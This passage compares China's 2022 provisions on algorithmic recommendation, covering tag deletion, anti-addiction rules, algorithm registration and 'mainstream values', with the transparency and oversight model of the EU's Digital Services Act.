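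### China's rules on recommendation algorithms

China has regulated recommenders directly since March 2022, through its *Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services*. Some of the duties resemble European ones. Companies must publish the basic principles, purposes and main workings of their algorithms and let people turn personalised recommendations off. They must also let users choose or delete the tags that describe their interests, which gives users more direct control than a "not interested" button. Iris could delete the tag "weight loss" instead of pressing the button on one video after another. But the tag would soon return if the platform inferred it again from her viewing time.

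The Chinese rules address manipulation more explicitly than Articles 27 and 38 of the DSA. They forbid companies to use algorithms to create fake accounts, likes or comments, or to manipulate rankings and search results. They also ban algorithmic models that lead users into addiction. In November 2024, before the Commission's findings on TikTok, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) began a campaign to stop platforms from keeping people hooked by pushing highly similar content.

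Companies disclose mainly to the state. Those whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms with the regulator and submit an assessment of their own risks. The regulator publishes only short descriptions, which give sellers and spammers little to exploit. But unlike the DSA, the rules don't provide access for independent researchers, who might catch what the regulator misses or prefers to ignore.

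The same rules require recommenders to promote "mainstream values", so the authority that inspects the algorithms also has an interest in what they recommend. If it pressed a platform to favour certain political posts, no independent auditor or researcher would have the data to show it. The DSA's tiers also depend on trust in the Commission, which keeps its test methods secret. However, TikTok can challenge the evidence in court, and vetted researchers can study the same feed.
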